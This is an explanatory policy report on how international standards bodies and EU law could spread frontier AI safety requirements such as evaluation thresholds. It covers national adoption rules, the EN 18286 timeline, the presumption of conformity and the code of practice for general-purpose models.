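# Can international standards spread frontier AI safety requirements from country to country?

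## Standards, frontier AI safety requirements and the case for joining them

A technical standard is a document of requirements or guidance that interested parties agree on in a standards body for repeated use. Standards specify the dimensions of screw threads, the construction of fire-resistant walls and the way a mobile phone communicates with a cell tower. Some are used only in the country where they were written, but international committees write others, which national bodies republish, legislators refer to in laws, and exporters follow to reach foreign customers. Safety requirements for electrical goods and medical devices have spread to many countries in this way.

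Governments and AI companies are writing safety rules for the most capable AI models, and the rules differ from place to place. International standards seem to offer a ready-made way to harmonize them. Whether they could depends on how standards become binding and on what exactly the AI rules require.

### Standards, regulations and checks

Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, adopts the international standards bodies' definition of a standard. The drafters must reach consensus on the text, a recognised body must approve it, and it must set out rules, guidance or characteristics for repeated use. Meeting this definition does not make a standard compulsory. Companies follow a standard because a customer insists on it, or because it describes better practice than they would have worked out alone.

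A *technical regulation*, by contrast, is a product requirement that is mandatory by law. It can have the same wording as a standard, since a legislature may write a standard's text into a statute or refer to it. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* uses the phrase "mandatory standard" to mean roughly the same thing.

The World Bank also sorts standards by what they do. Compatibility standards make things fit together, as a common rail gauge does. Measurement standards set how something is measured, and quality standards set the level a product or process has to reach. The World Bank compares measurement standards to a ruler and quality standards to a mark on it. A safety limit for an AI model would need both a measurement standard (an agreed test) and a quality standard (an agreed score).

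Compatibility standards are nearly self-enforcing, because a train built for the wrong gauge cannot run on the track. Makers have no such built-in incentive to follow safety standards, because they bear the cost of a safeguard while much of the benefit goes to other people. Roberts and Ziosi accordingly find that standards against harm to third parties usually need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure.

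Someone also has to check whether a product or organisation meets a standard or a law. This is called *conformity assessment*, and it covers testing, inspection and certification. The maker can do the checking and declare the result, or an independent body can do it.

### Who writes international standards

Three organisations dominate international standard-setting. Only the oldest, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is intergovernmental. It was founded in 1865 and covers telecommunications and radio. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* describes the other two, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1906) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1947), as federations of national standards bodies, which bring in experts from industry, government and universities. The national bodies include ANSI in the United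 States, BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany and SAC in China. ISO admits one member per country, and in 2024 it had 172 members and more than 25,000 standards and related documents on sale, according to its *Shaping the future through standards*.

Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the "high-risk" provisions of the EU AI Act, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025). Their joint AI committee is JTC 21.

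The corresponding ISO and IEC committee is SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), gives it a remit that includes terminology, data, trustworthiness and the testing of AI systems. In November 2024 its chair was American, ANSI supplied the committee manager, and the conveners of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

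### How an ISO/IEC standard comes about

The procedure is in the *Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations. A national body can join a committee as a participating member ("P-member"), which must vote and contribute, or as an observer. In joint ISO/IEC committees, each country has one vote, whatever its size.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Time for replies |
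| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | P-members decide whether to start | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
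| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, including those outside the committee | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same double majority | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | No vote | Within 6 weeks |

Some stages can be skipped. The chair may skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the subject is still developing, the committee can produce a Technical Specification instead, a lesser document that needs a two-thirds vote of P-members but no enquiry stage.

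Under the double majority, an enquiry draft can fail even when 70 percent of the P-members voting support it. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and nobody else votes. The draft passes the first test but fails the second, because 30 percent of the votes are against it. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the share against drops to 9 in 40, or 22.5 percent, and the draft passes. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons are not counted. A minority of a little over a quarter can therefore block a draft, but a single country cannot, however important it is to the industry in question.

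These rules define "consensus" as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and work can continue despite it, though the objector may appeal. This process applies while the draft is under discussion, but only the votes matter once the enquiry and approval ballots open.

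One round at each stage with the default periods adds up to 38 weeks of waiting for replies (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), and drafting and dealing with comments take further time. The World Bank analysed ISO's records for standards begun in 2015 or later and found an average of 2.3 years from start to publication in information technology, graphics and photography. Across sectors, the averages ranged from 2.0 years for food and agriculture to 3.2 for security, safety and risk. Each additional country on the committee is associated with only about three more days. Under ISO/IEC rules, the central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year.

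ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, took longer than the average to develop. It is a management-system standard for AI, so it covers how an organisation must run its processes and sets no level of safety for the product. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The published edition is dated 2023.

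### Frontier models and the duties of their developers

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if the model itself has not changed.

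A *frontier safety requirement* is a duty on the developers of frontier AI models. The most common is to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others require the developer to act on the results, by adding safeguards once the results reach a set threshold or by protecting the model against theft. A developer may also have to report serious incidents to an authority or publish a *safety framework*, its own policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what actions it takes.

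The requirement that most resembles a classic product standard is the *evaluation threshold*, a test result at or above which the developer must do something. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions about why laboratory experiments with dangerous viruses go wrong, and specialists answer 40 of them correctly on average. A developer whose model answers 40 or more correctly must install filters against requests for this kind of help before releasing it. The threshold is 40, and the method of measurement covers everything else, including the questions, the number of attempts the model gets, whether it may search the internet, and who grades the answers. Real thresholds come in several kinds, and many are far less clear-cut than this one.

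### The argument and its six conditions

Standards are an attractive way to spread frontier AI safety requirements because the system for them already exists and governments are used to it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, nearly 90 percent of world trade is subject to non-tariff measures, most of them linked to standards. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, argues that a shared standard can also help companies by bridging different national AI laws, whereas separate technical requirements raise the cost of compliance in each country. However, Roberts and Ziosi conclude from their case study of fairness in language models that traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical questions to more agile institutions.

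The case for putting frontier AI safety requirements into international standards is that once an international committee agrees on a requirement and publishes it as a standard, developers in many countries would come under the same duty, with the same practical effect, without their governments negotiating a treaty. Six things would have to be true for this to happen.

1. **National bodies copy the text unchanged.** Members of ISO and IEC have the right to republish the international text as a national standard. A code attached to the World Trade Organization's rules pushes them in that direction. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the code is voluntary and tells the bodies that accept it to use international standards as a basis for their own, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A basis, though, is less than an exact copy.

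2. **Laws give it effect.** A legislature or regulator has to turn the voluntary text into a duty, or at least into a recognised way of fulfilling one. The usual recommendation, which appears in an interview in CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), is that regulation should set broad outcomes and leave the technical detail to voluntary standards.

3. **Trade law discourages departures.** Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as its basis, except where they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Article 2.5 adds a reward. A regulation that serves a listed aim such as safety or national security, and accords with the international standard, enjoys a rebuttable presumption that it is no unnecessary obstacle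 to trade.

4. **The requirement gives the same result wherever it is applied.** If a laboratory in Tokyo and another in Paris test the same model under the same standard, the model should land on the same side of the threshold.

5. **The states and developers that matter agree on it while it is still current.** Those are the countries where frontier developers work, the countries whose markets such developers cannot ignore, and the developers themselves. They have to reach agreement before the models and tests they are discussing have gone out of date.

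6. **Drafting does not empty it of content.** A committee that cannot agree on a threshold can still agree that every developer "shall establish thresholds", and publish that. Much depends on who is in the room. In ISO's committees for information technology, graphics and photography, 69 percent of members come from industry and 9 percent from government, on the World Bank's figures.

The second, fourth, fifth and sixth of these conditions are essential. Without legal effect, a standard is only advice, which a developer may drop when following it becomes expensive. A contract can also bind a developer, but only towards the other party. A requirement that gives different results in different places would spread the same wording without the same level of safety. If the countries that host the leading developers stay out, or the text arrives two generations of models late, the standard may be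 widely adopted and still fail to cover the models it was meant for. The sixth condition is the easiest to overlook, because a text that requires nothing of substance can easily satisfy all the others.

The first and third conditions help but are not essential. A law can cite the international document directly, without a national copy, and governments can settle on the same text because they find it useful, without pressure from trade law. The European Union is an exception on copying. The International Chamber of Commerce points out that an ISO or IEC standard remains voluntary there unless the European bodies adopt it, because the legal benefit attaches to harmonised standards, which are European texts written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN or CENELEC must therefore adopt a requirement before it can enter EU law by that route.

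The indispensable conditions also conflict with one another. Softening the text is the quickest way to win over a hesitant country or company, but this helps meet the fifth condition while making the sixth harder to meet. Specifying a test's questions, tools and scoring more exactly makes two laboratories more likely to agree, but it also means that a new generation of models will make the test obsolete sooner.

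## How one international text becomes many national standards

The first of the six conditions is that national standards bodies copy an international text unchanged. European bodies often have to, but elsewhere each body decides standard by standard and may alter the text before publishing it, so an ISO standard that a country has "adopted" may differ from the original.

### Identical, modified and not equivalent

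ISO/IEC's *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), usually called Guide 21-1, gives ISO and IEC a common vocabulary for describing how closely a national standard follows an international one. The guide is still in force and was last confirmed in October 2023, according to the standards catalogue Genorma's *ISO/IEC Guide 21-1:2005* (2005).

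A national standard is *identical* if it has the same technical content, structure and wording as the international one, or is an exact translation of it. The national body may still make small editorial changes, such as turning decimal commas into points, correcting misprints, replacing "lifts" with "elevators", or adding an advisory annex that doesn't change the requirements. These changes must preserve the "vice versa principle", which is that anything that complies with either standard also complies with the other.

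In a *modified* adoption, the national body changes the technical content but identifies and explains each change, and keeps the structure close enough to compare the two texts easily. The national standard may require less than the international text, require more, or offer an alternative, so the vice versa principle, that whatever complies with one text also complies with the other, no longer holds.

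A national standard is *not equivalent* if its content and structure differ and the national body has not clearly identified the changes, or if only a minority of the international provisions remain. ISO and IEC do not count this as adoption.

The table shows the guide's examples, which come from an imaginary country called XYZ, beside the invented evaluation threshold from the previous section. Under that threshold, a developer must install filters if its model answers 40 or more of 100 virology questions correctly.

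| Degree | Example in Guide 21-1 | What a country might do with the invented AI threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | XYZ's standard on environmental testing, taken from IEC 60068-1 | Translate the text and put a national cover on it |
| Modified | XYZ's standard on current transformers, based on IEC 60185 | Lower the threshold to 30 and explain the change in an annex |
| Not equivalent | XYZ's standard on divers' watches and accessories, related to ISO 6425 | Write new questions, drop the threshold and list none of the changes |

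A model that scores 35 needs filters under the country's modified version but not under the international standard. A developer that installs filters at 30 complies with both, while one that waits until 40 complies only with the international standard.

Whether a country discloses its changes to an international standard can matter more than how large they are. A country that reprints the entire standard and adds its own requirements has made a modified adoption if it lists and explains the additions. If it does not, the result may be non-equivalent. One reason ISO/IEC give for insisting on disclosure is that people keep asking whether visible deviations are still necessary, so these tend to disappear, while hidden ones can remain after they are no longer justified.

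Small changes also accumulate. Suppose one country lowers the AI threshold to 30, and another keeps it at 40 but lets the model search the internet during the test. Each has made only one change, but their versions now differ in two ways, and a developer cannot use its result from one country in the other. References to other documents can cause less obvious problems. Many standards leave the test method to a separate standard. If a national body replaces that standard with a document of its own whose text is not identical, the whole adoption becomes "modified". If an AI standard kept its test questions in a separate document to make them easier to update, it would be only as uniform as the national versions of that document.

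The guide accepts several reasons for deviating from the international text, including national security, the protection of human health or safety, and basic differences of climate, geography or technology. Most makers of lamps or pumps will rarely encounter the security exception. But frontier AI requirements are about security and safety, so a government that wanted its own threshold for AI help with biological weapons could cite an accepted reason.

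### The European duty to copy

The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC, one per country, have much less freedom. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), they must publish every European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. According to CEN's *Date of withdrawal*, members normally have three months to announce a new standard and six months to publish it and withdraw conflicting ones.

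A member that voted against a standard usually has to publish it too. CEN adopts a standard if at least 55 percent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 percent of the voting countries' population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 percent of weighted votes.

If a standard fails on this count, CEN and CENELEC count only the votes of members from the European Economic Area (EEA). Suppose that in a CEN ballot, Germany and the five non-EEA members (Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia) vote against a draft and everyone else votes for it. The countries in favour have about 59 percent of the population of all members, so the draft fails the first count. They have about 82 percent of the population of EEA members, so it passes the second. Germany then has to publish the standard, but the five others do not,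 because a standard approved this way binds non-EEA members only if they voted for it.

The duty applies before the standard exists. Once the technical board accepts a project, a "standstill" normally begins, during which members may not publish a new or revised national standard that could prejudice the European one. After the European standard is published, a national standard may not contradict it, alter it or add requirements within its scope. A member that discovers an urgent safety problem has to propose an amendment to the European text, a process that should take no more than four months under the rules.

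If a European Standard set a threshold for AI, no member could publish a weaker or stricter national standard on the same subject. A country that wanted a stricter threshold would have to legislate. The rules can't prevent that, because they bind standards bodies only "within the limits of their legal competence".

Members have a strong reason to comply. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the changes introduced in the CEN and CENELEC bylaws* (2021), a member in serious breach has three months to correct it. After that, the general assembly can expel the member by a two-thirds vote.

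### How ISO and IEC texts enter Europe

These duties cover only European Standards. DKE, Germany's electrotechnical standards organisation, points out that an ISO or IEC text must therefore become a European Standard before they apply. Two agreements make this step easier.

The Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN signed in 1991, lets their committees choose how closely to cooperate. KAN, a German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards, describes the options in *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*. Two committees may agree not to cooperate, or they may exchange information or send representatives to each other's meetings. At the closest level, they develop a standard jointly, with one committee in the lead, and adopt it in parallel.

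The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same job for IEC and CENELEC, replacing the 1991 Lugano and 1996 Dresden agreements. CENELEC's *Development of Frankfurt Agreement deliverables* explains that IEC does most of the drafting and CENELEC adopts the result through a parallel procedure. The agreement covers full International Standards but not Technical Specifications. A committee might well choose a Technical Specification for frontier AI because the science is unsettled.

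IEC and CENELEC vote on a text in parallel, and IEC can approve it when CENELEC does not. In that case, according to CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*, the European committee can either propose leaving the standard out of the European collection or draft "common modifications", which are changes that apply throughout Europe. With common modifications, the 34 national versions match one another but differ from IEC's.

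CEN-CENELEC give priority to work with ISO where appropriate, provided that the international standards meet European legal and market needs and that major players outside Europe also implement them. They would have less reason to prioritize an international AI standard that American or Chinese developers ignored.

At the end of 2025, 11,432 of the 22,809 European Standards, about half, were identical to ISO or IEC standards, according to the *CEN and CENELEC Annual Report 2025*. Among the standards published that year, the share was 59 percent (843 of 1,433). An international text that passes the parallel vote can become 34 national standards within months. This has happened thousands of times, which is the best evidence for the first condition.

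However, Electrosuisse's *Tätigkeitsbericht des CES-Präsidenten* (2026), a report by the president of the Swiss electrotechnical committee, describes growing political pressure to launch separate EU standards. It also notes that Switzerland is losing strategic influence in CENELEC because it is outside the EEA.

Countries without any such duty also adopt European standards. CEN-CENELEC count 9,543 new adoptions in 2025 by countries outside their membership. The figure shows that foreign bodies find the standards useful, but it does not distinguish those that matter in practice from those that are only listed in a national catalogue.

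### EN 18286 in Britain

EN 18286 shows how far a standard's text can spread without the law it supports. JTC 21 wrote it to support the EU AI Act. It describes the quality management system that a provider needs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Its topics include who is responsible for what, how the provider manages data, and how it monitors systems after sale and reports serious incidents.

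National standards bodies add their own prefixes to the text's number. DIN (2026) issued a draft in German and English, dated March 2026, as DIN EN 18286. The British Standards Institution announced BS EN 18286:2026 on 23 July (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). Estonia's standards body, EVS, presented EVS-EN 18286:2026 on 21 August (*EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act*, 2026).

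In Germany and Estonia, the standard serves Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Act is not part of British law, but BSI publishes the standard anyway because it is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. KAN's *New CEN and CENELEC membership concept* explains that BSI no longer satisfied the membership rules after Brexit, so the two organisations created a category for bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU on regulatory convergence. BSI's governance rights changed somewhat, but according to CEN-CENELEC its technical rights and obligations did not. It still votes on European Standards and has to adopt them on the terms for non-EEA members.

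A London company that sells recruitment software to employers in Germany has to comply with the AI Act. It can buy the standard from BSI as BS EN 18286 and work from the same requirements as a competitor in Berlin. If it sells only to British employers, for use in Britain, the Act places no duty on it and it can ignore the standard. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) accordingly advertises the standard as helping companies access EU markets.

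Britain has the standard's text and number, and a title that mentions EU regulation, but it does not have the legal obligation. Even within the EU, the obligation comes from the Act, not from a national body publishing the standard, and the legal benefit of following the standard depends on a separate decision by the European Commission. A national body's catalogue is therefore poor evidence of what companies in its country have to do.

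EN 18286 is also mild evidence that not everyone will share one international text. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but Europe still wrote a separate standard for the obligations in its own law. EN 18286 includes a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that follows the international text need not start again, but it still has more work to do.

### From a British code to a European standard

A text can also start in one country and later become a regional or international standard. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security, with 13 guidelines for makers of connected devices such as cameras, toys and door locks. The first guideline was a ban on default passwords. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of Europe's three official standards bodies, turned the code into a Technical Specification in February 2019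 and a full European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

Other countries took it up quickly. Finland based a security label for consumer devices on ETSI's text in November 2019, and Singapore launched a labelling scheme that draws on it in October 2020. The two governments agreed in 2021 to recognise each other's labels. Australia issued a voluntary code with 13 matching principles in September 2020.

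Governments first copied the whole text while it was voluntary, and the binding laws that came later covered less of it. Britain's rules for connected products took effect in April 2024 and Australia's in March 2026. Both impose only three duties drawn from the 13 areas, all cheap to meet and easy to check: makers must avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. Neither country sets a minimum period for those updates.

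Britain has since used the same route for AI. In January 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which it had planned from the start to take to ETSI. ETSI issued a Technical Specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and a European Standard, EN 304 223, around the end of that year. The process was much faster than the 2.3-year average for ISO information technology standards, presumably in part because ETSI began with a finished draft that Britain had already put out for consultation.

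The AI code deals with attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data or stealing a model. It overlaps with the frontier safety requirements, which include protection against theft. But the code does not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and its quick progress is weak evidence of how ETSI's members would receive one, because most companies already claim to want good security practice, while a threshold could stop them from releasing a product.

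### Where the copies differ

Even in Europe, CEN-CENELEC recognise two kinds of national difference. An "A-deviation" records that a country's law conflicts with part of the standard. The national body must cite the exact legal provision and make its final request no later than the public enquiry on the draft. A "special national condition" covers circumstances that a country cannot readily change, such as its climate or the way it earths its electrical supply. These conditions are listed in an annex to the standard. A national body that cannot implement a decision because of national regulations must do everything in its power to get those regulations changed.

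National electrical standards often differ for physical reasons. China's standard for the safety of audio, video and computer equipment, GB 4943.1-2022, is a modified adoption of IEC 62368-1. The IEC text ordinarily assumes use at up to 2,000 metres above sea level. China has towns far higher than that, so equipment sold in China must be suitable for 5,000 metres unless it carries a warning restricting it to lower altitudes. Thin air insulates less well, so the gaps between live parts have to be about 1.48 times as wide.

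A manufacturer can build every unit with the wider gap and sell it in both markets. The deviation costs money, but the international standard still serves its purpose because the stricter design passes everywhere. An AI developer could likewise meet one country's stricter threshold in every market. Looser national thresholds would be more damaging, as would tests so different that passing one is no evidence of being able to pass another.

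The United States and China each have a modified version of IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, which tells manufacturers how to manage the risks of their devices, kept the body of ISO's 2007 text word for word. But its annexes listed seven points on which following that text would not satisfy EU law. For example, ISO's version let manufacturers disregard negligible risks, whereas EU law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible. Manufacturers who read only the body would have missed the difference. CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards* still does not count annexes relating a standard to EU law as modifications, on the ground that they leave the technical content unchanged.

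The United States relies heavily on standards from its own private organisations. ANSI, the American member of ISO, accredits these organisations but does not write standards itself. American electricians, for instance, follow the National Fire Protection Association's National Electrical Code rather than the IEC's standard for wiring in buildings. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, but does not require them to choose ISO or IEC over an American organisation. An ISO standard on frontier AI would therefore not automatically become American practice, and American companies might prefer a domestic standard that they could revise sooner.

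China's policy favours international texts more than its reputation suggests. Its 2021 national standardisation plan aimed to convert more than 85 percent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025. But conversion includes modified adoptions, such as the one for electronic equipment, so the target is a poor guide to how many Chinese standards satisfy the vice versa principle.

Of all the AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to meeting the first condition. Australia published it as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, China as GB/T 45081-2024 and Japan as JIS Q 42001:2025, each as an identical adoption. Britain has adopted it too, but BSI calls it BS ISO/IEC 42001 in its July announcement and BS EN ISO/IEC 42001 on its product page for EN 18286. "EN" marks a text that CEN and CENELEC have adopted and that their members must publish. If the name without "EN" is correct, Britain adopted the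 standard by choice, as the standstill rules allow where no European Standard exists.

These countries were all able to publish the same text even though they regulate AI in very different ways. It probably helped that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which leaves each organisation to set its own objectives and assess its own risks, so national bodies have few reasons to deviate from it. Governments could disagree about a fixed test score, and under Guide 21-1, each could change the number and still call the result an adoption.

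## How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

The second of the six conditions is that laws give a standard some force, which they can do in several ways. The European Union gives a legal advantage to companies that follow certain standards. American regulators can make a standard binding by naming it in a rule, while California's law on frontier AI only requires developers to explain how they use standards. China issues some standards that are compulsory from the start.

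### The European method since 1985

Until 1985, the European Community tried to write the technical details of products into its directives. Every member state had to agree to them, and negotiations over a single type of product could last for years. The Council then adopted the New Approach, which EU product law still follows. The law states *essential requirements*, which are broad aims, and leaves the detail to standards. EU law on toys, for example, bans parts that very young children could choke on. The standard EN 71-1 describes a cylinder of a set size, and any part that fits inside it is too small.

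The method has five steps:

1. The legislature passes a law containing essential requirements.
2. The Commission sends a *standardisation request* with a deadline to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, which may decline it.
3. The standards body drafts the text, and its national members comment and vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses whether the text covers the relevant legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, giving its number and title but not its text.

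Citation creates the *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. In its answers to common questions about AI standards, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a company that sells recruitment software follows a cited standard on data quality. An authority that suspects that the training data is biased has to show that the software breaks the law. If the company had used its own method instead, it would have to convince the authority that the method was good enough.

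The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so each harmonised standard for the AI Act will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. An authority can also rebut the presumption in a particular case. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to the standard itself, the Commission may withdraw the citation or restrict it to part of the text.

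Companies are free to ignore a harmonised standard, so citing one in law would not bind them all to the same evaluation threshold. If a cited standard contained the invented virology threshold of 40 correct answers, a developer could still set its own at 60 and argue that this satisfies the Act equally well. Developers would have a strong incentive to follow the standard, because it would be the easiest way to comply and an obvious yardstick for judging other ways, but that incentive is weaker than a common rule.

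### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete these steps for the AI Act. The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time, so JTC 21 began drafting for a law whose wording could change.

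The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the next month CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. It kept the ten areas, described the subject as "technically complex and novel", and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. JTC 21 missed that deadline too. The first standard it would finish was EN 18286, and the public enquiry on it did not open until 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

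By then the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had taken emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The work has remained contentious, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called for more openness.

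The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026.

| Part of the process | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the first request to the public enquiry | 22 May 2023 to 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
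| From the enquiry to adoption | 30 October 2025 to 12 July 2026 | 8 months |
| From adoption to citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

The whole process took almost 41 months, most of it spent on drafting, so a faster vote or Commission decision would have saved little time. Drafting a standard on evaluation thresholds would probably take even longer, because experts have far more experience with quality management than with tests for dangerous capabilities.

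JTC 21 might have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The 2025 request allows harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC texts only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU "values and principles". An international standard on frontier AI would have to meet the same conditions before compliance with it could create a presumption of conformity in Europe.

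The Act also does not clearly extend the presumption of conformity to the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 8 to 15, but that duty is in Article 17, in Section 3. Amendments that the EU passed in July 2026 mention a presumption for both sections, so the legislators evidently assume that one exists for Article 17, but they did not change Article 40(1). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promotes harmonised standards as a source of legal certainty, which this gap slightly weakens.

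### How late standards delayed the law

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before that date, and the Commission cited it ten weeks after. Other standards were further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had reached public enquiry only in May.

Six days before the deadline, the EU postponed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included the late standards, the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities.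 The regulation was also part of a wider drive to simplify EU digital law, so the late standards may have made it easier to justify a delay that many companies wanted anyway.

The Act's duties did not depend on standards, so a company could have complied by its own methods from August 2026. But the legislators judged that complying without standards would cost too much. The EU had relied so heavily on voluntary standards that it suspended the law partly because they were missing.

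The duties for general-purpose AI models, by contrast, began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible for them, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 as planned. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These models had no harmonised standards either, but they did have a code of practice. This suggests that regulators can start enforcement with a quickly written code while a standard is delayed in committee. The comparison is imperfect, because one office deals with relatively few model developers, whereas the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries.

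### What frontier models have instead of a standard

Article 40 allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). Such standards could support the duties in Article 55 for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's closest equivalent to frontier models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties largely match frontier safety requirements.

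However, the process cannot begin until the Commission requests a standard, and it does not appear to have requested one for general-purpose models. Its 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, and its FAQ describes the current work in the same way. By January 2026 it was holding back standards for general-purpose models to try out the code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. If it issued a request in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would apply from May 2030.

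In the meantime, Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on the code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with developers, researchers and others, and the Commission has endorsed it. The code does not create a presumption of conformity. The legislators confirmed this in 2026 and gave the limited legal effect as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

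The Act also provides for *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver.

| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications | Code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | The Commission | Experts whom the AI Office invites, with input from providers and others |
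| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited it | Presumption of conformity | The provider may use it to show compliance, but gets no presumption |
| What a company must do if it does not follow it | Show that it complies by other adequate means | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent | Show that it complies by other adequate means |
| In place for general-purpose models | No | No | Yes |

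The code has more practical force than the table may suggest. A developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, has the same legal duties as one that signs, but has to explain to the AI Office how it meets them. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

By law, however, providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. If JTC 21 wrote a weaker standard, it could lower the level of safety, because developers who followed it would gain a presumption of conformity that the code never gave them and lose most of their reason to keep to the stricter text.

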